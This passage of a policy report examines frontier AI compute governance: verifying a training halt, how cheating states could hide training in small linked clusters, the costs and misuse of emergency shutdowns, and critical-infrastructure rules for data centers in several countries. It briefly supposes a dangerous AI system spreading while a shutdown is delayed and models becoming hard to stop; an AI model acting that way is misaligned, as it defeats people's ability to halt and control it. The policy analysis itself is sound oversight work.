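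A simpler method is to limit the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip produced 10,000 tokens per second, the group would need only about 20 megabits per second to send its answers. Sending a 2-terabyte gradient over that connection would take nine days, compared with the 5 seconds available for each step in Larch's training run. The group could keep serving customers but could hardly take part in ordinary training across many groups.

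Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible, even in the near future, with strong political support and physical access to data centers, although most of the technical methods they describe still need years of development. Concentration makes the politics easier because fewer governments have to take part when fewer countries have large amounts of compute.

### Smaller clusters and better methods

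An agreement that covered only the largest sites would push violators toward smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating state to split its training among many modest clusters, and they warn that inspectors may need to monitor groups of around 5,000 chips. Such a cluster would draw about 10 megawatts, and Epoch AI already has trouble finding sites below about 100 megawatts.

Better training methods would make the problem worse over time. Suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips and 100 days to train today. If methods keep halving the computation needed every eight months, C chips starting m months from now would need:

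days = 100 × (100,000 / C) / 2^(m/8)

| Hidden chips | Starting today | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 5,000 | 2,000 days | 250 days |
| Four linked clusters | 500 days | 63 days |
| Twenty linked clusters | 100 days | 13 days |

The table ignores the time lost to slow links between clusters, and the halving might slow under a halt, since researchers would have less compute for experiments. MIRI's draft also restricts research to slow the halving, but research is much harder to monitor than a building. A limit on the size of training runs would probably have to fall every few years to remain equally strict.

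*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that energy regulation is most relevant where dangerous AI depends on large, visible infrastructure that needs permits. Frontier training fits that description today, but it may fit less well after several years of a halt if developers have learned to do the same work with far less electricity.

### The cost and misuse of an off switch

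Stopping the five largest sites would waste about $1.1 billion of chip value a month, not counting lost services. A complete shutdown would also harm people who depend on AI without knowing it, much as the strikes on Yandex disrupted payments and medical devices. Halting only training would cause smaller losses, because the sites could keep answering users' requests, but inspectors would have to verify that the machines were doing nothing else.

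High costs can discourage people from using an emergency shutdown switch even when they should. A developer that expects a false alarm to cost millions of dollars may wait for more evidence, and a dangerous system could use that time to spread. Stopping a single job in software costs much less, so staff can do it more often.

A government could also use the power to order a shutdown for its own purposes. It might threaten to shut down a company that had refused a military contract, or stop a model that was helping its opponents. A single order could stop more if there were fewer developers and sites. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who could trigger a shutdown, what it would cover and what would justify it.

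Requiring several officials to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk of abuse but also slow the response. One compromise would be to let a single duty officer pause a model for a few hours and require a court or a second agency to approve a longer pause.

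## Should AI data centers be designated critical infrastructure?

Designating data centers as critical infrastructure can make them harder to damage and quicker to recover, but only if the designation comes with enforceable duties. It does much less to keep model weights secret. Protection from power cuts, a common benefit of designation, has little value for a site that only trains models. The European Union and Australia already impose duties on many data centers, the United Kingdom is preparing to, and the United States relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. None of them has separate rules for sites that train frontier models.

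### From a label to a legal duty

The UK shows that designation as critical infrastructure need not bring matching duties. In September 2024, the government made data centers its fourteenth sector of critical national infrastructure, alongside sectors such as water, energy and health. The designation includes data centers run by cloud companies, according to Out-Law's *Value of data centres to UK economy highlighted by government action*. The House of Commons Library explains that owners gained a team of senior officials watching for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help in coordinating the emergency services. Their sites also became exempt from planned power cuts during electricity shortages.

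The label did not require owners to do anything in return. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called the government's claim that it would protect data centers from cyberattacks "somewhat optimistic."

More than two years after the designation, data center owners still have no duties under it, because imposing them requires legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make data centers "essential services" under existing security regulations. According to the UK Government's *Data centres*, owners would have to manage risks to their systems, limit the effects of incidents and report serious ones. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could enter buildings, interview staff and impose daily fines. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records that the House of Commons passed the bill in June 2026 and that a House of Lords committee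 was examining it in September. Even once the bill passes, the duties will start only after further regulations and codes of practice, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*.

In the United States, a 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The government divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency. Data centers have no sector of their own and fall mainly under information technology, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads. A separate sector would probably bring a lead agency and an industry council for data centers, but it would not by itself require operators to add physical protections such as fences.

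### Four systems compared

The table shows the UK rules as the bill would set them, because the current designation has no duties to compare.

| | United Kingdom (bill) | European Union | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Data centers, including those that serve only their owner | Providers of data center and cloud services, but not in-house data centers | Commercial data storage and processing, mainly for governments or other critical infrastructure | All data centers, as part of the IT sector |
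| Size threshold | 1 MW of IT load, or 10 MW if the owner is the only user | Generally 50 employees, or over €10 million in both turnover and balance sheet | None; it depends on the customers | None |
| Physical security | Proportionate measures for the systems the service relies on | Measures against all hazards, including those to the physical surroundings of IT systems | A written program for physical, staff, supply chain and cyber risks | No general duty |
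| Incident reports | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | 12 hours for a cyber incident that seriously disrupts an essential service, 72 for others | 72 hours for cyber incidents under a 2022 law, once CISA's rules apply |
| Regulator | Technology secretary and Ofcom, jointly | National authorities | Department of Home Affairs | CISA leads, mostly without regulatory powers |
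| Maximum fine | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, in the bill as introduced | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for larger companies | Fixed amounts, not linked to turnover | None for weak security |

Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the UK's thresholds and its joint regulator, and Comms Council UK (2026) gives the reporting deadlines.

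The EU column comes from the NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that member states had to apply from October 2024. A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, deals more directly with sabotage and natural disasters. It requires critical companies to write resilience plans and allows them to request background checks on staff in sensitive jobs. But it exempts digital infrastructure from those provisions, on the grounds that NIS2 already does enough. The exemption avoids duplication but leaves out some of the measures that would be most useful at a frontier site.

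Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, whether a data center qualifies as critical infrastructure depends on whose data it handles. A small data center that mainly stores records for a hospital network can qualify, while a very large one that only trains a private company's models may not.

The fines also differ greatly. For an owner with $50 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum would be $2 billion in the UK and $1 billion in the EU. A 1-gigawatt site loses $2 billion in eight months if its chips sit idle. Singapore, which passed a licensing law in October 2026, allows fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of turnover within Singapore, rather than worldwide. *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need a license.

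### The debate in Washington

A House subcommittee considered designating AI data centers as critical infrastructure at a hearing in late April 2026, after Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reports that all the witnesses agreed Congress should follow the UK in recognizing data centers as a sector. The UK had only given data centers the label at that point, so the witnesses were endorsing a fairly weak measure. Several of them represented industry groups that would take part in a new sector's work.

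American sites face domestic threats as well as foreign ones. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) describes a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center.

In May, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced the Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act, which calls for a national strategy to defend data centers and protect the people around them. Some of his constituents live within 100 feet of a data center, according to his office (*Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers*, 2026). The bill is unusual because it treats data centers as a danger to their neighbors as well as something to protect.

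The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and calls on Congress to replace the existing mix of state and sector rules with a single federal framework. The framework is meant to update security requirements and make building easier, but these aims could conflict if strict rules slow construction. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, urged policymakers in November to consider protecting the buildings that daily life depends on.

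The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a center where companies and the government could share information about AI security threats, and for technical standards for high-security data centers that would serve the military and intelligence agencies. It did not propose a new critical infrastructure sector. The standards could eventually influence commercial sites, but the plan did not require owners to adopt them.

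The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in July 2026, lists 12 voluntary principles and does not call for designation. The first is that security staff should help choose a site before the company buys or leases the land, because neighbors, local threats and the legal system are hard to change later. This is good advice for frontier sites, where the location determines much of the risk. Another principle recommends using fewer products and vendors, which makes updates easier but conflicts with the variety of suppliers that helps protect against covert sabotage.

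### What the White House accord covers

Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

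None of these deadlines is specifically about physical security, though the January standards could include rules on who may enter a site or handle its hardware. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They do not include Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, which own the chips at three of the five largest sites. Anthropic and OpenAI could write the standards into their rental contracts, but they do not control entry to the sites themselves.

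### Who may stop a drone?

Data center owners in the United States can watch for drones but generally may not stop them. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and jamming its radio signals is usually illegal. Certain federal agencies may disable drones, and a law passed in December 2025 extended this power to trained state and local police in some situations.

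Calling the police does little to stop a fast attack. A drone flying at 180 km per hour, roughly the speed of an Iranian Shahed, covers 5 km in 100 seconds.

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Matt Van Epps have proposed the Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, which would let owners of critical infrastructure defend their airspace against drones. Owners could have guns, nets and directed-energy weapons, which disable a drone with a beam. The bill followed warnings from investors about domestic terrorism against AI data centers, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Cotton told the outlet that AI data centers could qualify if the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Energy Department, designated them as high-risk sites. This designation would apply to individual sites, so Congress could give a frontier site counter-drone powers without creating a critical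 infrastructure sector for data centers.

A critic quoted in the same article objected to giving such powers to companies with "profit motives, competitive interests, and minimal public accountability." A guard might also mistake a journalist's or a neighbor's drone for a weapon, and bullets or wreckage could land on houses 100 feet away. An owner with broad powers could block legitimate scrutiny, such as the drone video of Meta's Prometheus. Police or federal crews stationed at the few largest sites would provide faster protection without arming private companies, though taxpayers might have to pay.

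### Intelligence, electricity and minimum standards

Supporters expect designation to bring data center owners better warnings. A company can find intruders in its own network, but it depends on the government for intelligence about a foreign agency's plans. Some sharing already happens without a designation, since the IT industry's information-sharing center includes data center providers, as its director told the House hearing. Robert Mayer of the trade group USTelecom still saw a benefit in a separate council for them. The main gain would probably be a clear point of contact and faster access to classified warnings, which matter most against the state attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

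Priority for electricity is a more doubtful benefit. A 1-gigawatt site uses about as much power as three million average British homes, so sparing it in a shortage means cutting off more people elsewhere. That may be justified if hospitals and payment systems rely on the site, but it is much harder to justify for a training run, which can stop and continue later from a saved copy. Training sites could even be among the first to reduce their use. A designation that covers both kinds of site equally would give training sites a priority they don't need.

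Minimum standards have stronger support. The UK government argues that an outage can cost the country far more than it costs the operator, so commercial pressure alone produces too little security. In July 2022, two data centers serving a London hospital group failed in a heat wave, which took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. Ten operators earn 80% of the UK industry's revenue, so a failure at one can affect many customers.

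The trade group techUK replied that existing rules and contracts already deal with the risks. But it also acknowledged in a report on climate risks that some companies treat standards as a "routine formality," according to the House of Commons Library. CyberScoop reports that the computers that control a building's cooling and doors often stay in service for many years, and that many are badly configured and reachable from the internet. Better standards might fix this, since a regulator could require owners to disconnect or protect these computers at modest cost.

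For frontier sites, the quality of the rules matters more than their existence. A duty to take "proportionate" measures could require a great deal from the owner of a $30 billion site, or it could require nothing new. A regulator could adopt the far more specific measures in NIST's SP 800-239 and the SL5 draft.

### Cost, duplication, target lists and local consent

Compliance costs would fall most heavily on small operators. If reports, audits and extra staff cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.01% of the price of a $30 billion site, but it could be a serious expense for a 1-megawatt data center. For a frontier site, delay could cost more than compliance, so the rules should be in place before construction starts.

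Complaints about duplicate regulation are fair. In the UK, the Information Commissioner regulates cloud services, while the technology secretary and Ofcom would regulate data centers. A cloud company that runs its own data centers might have to answer to all three about one incident. A shared reporting form would reduce the duplication without removing any duty.

Some opponents fear that designation would produce a list of targets, but this is a weak objection for frontier sites, whose locations are already public. A country can also designate a whole sector without listing its sites, or keep the list confidential, as Australia does with its register. Details such as which substation a site depends on, or which repairs it has postponed, are more sensitive than its location. A government database of these weaknesses would be valuable to an attacker, so the regulator should collect only the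 details it needs and protect them well.

Residents worry that the "critical" label will become a reason to ignore them. The AI Now Institute describes a US federal drive to override state and local authority over AI data centers. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK planners must give substantial weight to the national need for data centers, and that developers can ask a national minister to decide instead of the local authority. These rules come from planning law rather than the UK's 2024 critical infrastructure designation, so a country could adopt either without the other. Still, the designation makes it easier to argue that the national interest should prevail.

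The UK has also offered incentives through its Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, which gives strategic projects faster grid connections if they meet tests of local benefit. A US designation law could state that it does not override local zoning. Such a clause might also make the law easier to pass after the votes of November 2026.

### How well do these rules fit AI?

These systems were designed with little attention to frontier AI. Clark and colleagues put the UK's total data center capacity at about 2 gigawatts, less than twice the IT power of Colossus 2. At Colossus 2, each megawatt powers about 1,200 H100-equivalents, so the UK's 1-megawatt threshold would apply the same basic duties to a site with 1,200 H100-equivalents as to one with more than a million. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that AI data centers had mostly been treated like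 other data centers, with no focused effort to secure them.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, rents its training site from another company. The UK bill would cover the site because it is well over 1 megawatt. EU law would cover the landlord as a service provider. If Larch instead bought the building and used it only for its own work, the site would probably fall outside NIS2's definition of a data center service. Australian law probably would not cover the site in either case, because it does not process data for the government or other critical infrastructure. In the United States, the site would be part of the IT sector, with no general duty to secure the building.

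Suppose a spy uses a stolen Larch password to copy the weights slowly from the rented machines. The power, cooling and doors all work, and no customer notices a problem. The UK rules focus on the security and continuity of the landlord's service, so the landlord might see nothing to report. A broader category covers any other incident with a significant impact in the UK, and it might apply if someone discovered the theft. Australian law covers loss of confidentiality, but its 12-hour deadline applies only to incidents that disrupt an essential service. The EU comes closest to addressing theft. A 2024 regulation requires data center providers to report any breach of physical access, as well as suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of data connected with their service. All of these duties depend on somebody noticing the theft, which a skilled spy would try to prevent.

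In February 2026, a UK minister asked an MP to withdraw an amendment on reporting AI risks, saying the bill was "technology-agnostic," according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. In October, the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, as Telecompaper reports in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The government's amendment could improve knowledge of incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in July, but it does not create a category for frontier sites.

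Critical infrastructure laws aim to keep services running, so they are poorly suited to emergency shutdowns. An owner could stop a dangerous model without breaking these laws, though it might have to report the interruption. The greater danger is that owners will build so many automatic backups to satisfy a continuity rule that a model becomes hard to stop. A regulator could prevent this by requiring owners to test a shutdown command as well as a recovery plan.

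Designation could also help with a shutdown. The UK bill would give Ofcom an address and a named representative for every site above the threshold, so officials would at least know whom to contact. In Australia, the minister can authorize orders to an owner that is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious incident affecting critical infrastructure. The UK bill as introduced would let a minister give directions when a threat to computer systems endangers national security. Either power might apply if a model were breaking into hospital computer systems, but neither clearly applies to a model that looks dangerous in training and has not yet attacked anything.

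A government could create a separate tier for frontier AI with relatively little paperwork, because few sites would be covered. The United States has more than 4,000 data centers, while Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites worldwide. But size alone should not determine every duty. A small site with one server can hold a complete copy of a frontier model, so rules against theft should apply wherever the weights are stored. Defenses against drones make more sense at the largest sites, regardless of how their chips are used. Guaranteed electricity should depend on whether hospitals, banks or emergency services need the site. The owner would have to tell the regulator when the site's use changed, since the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next.
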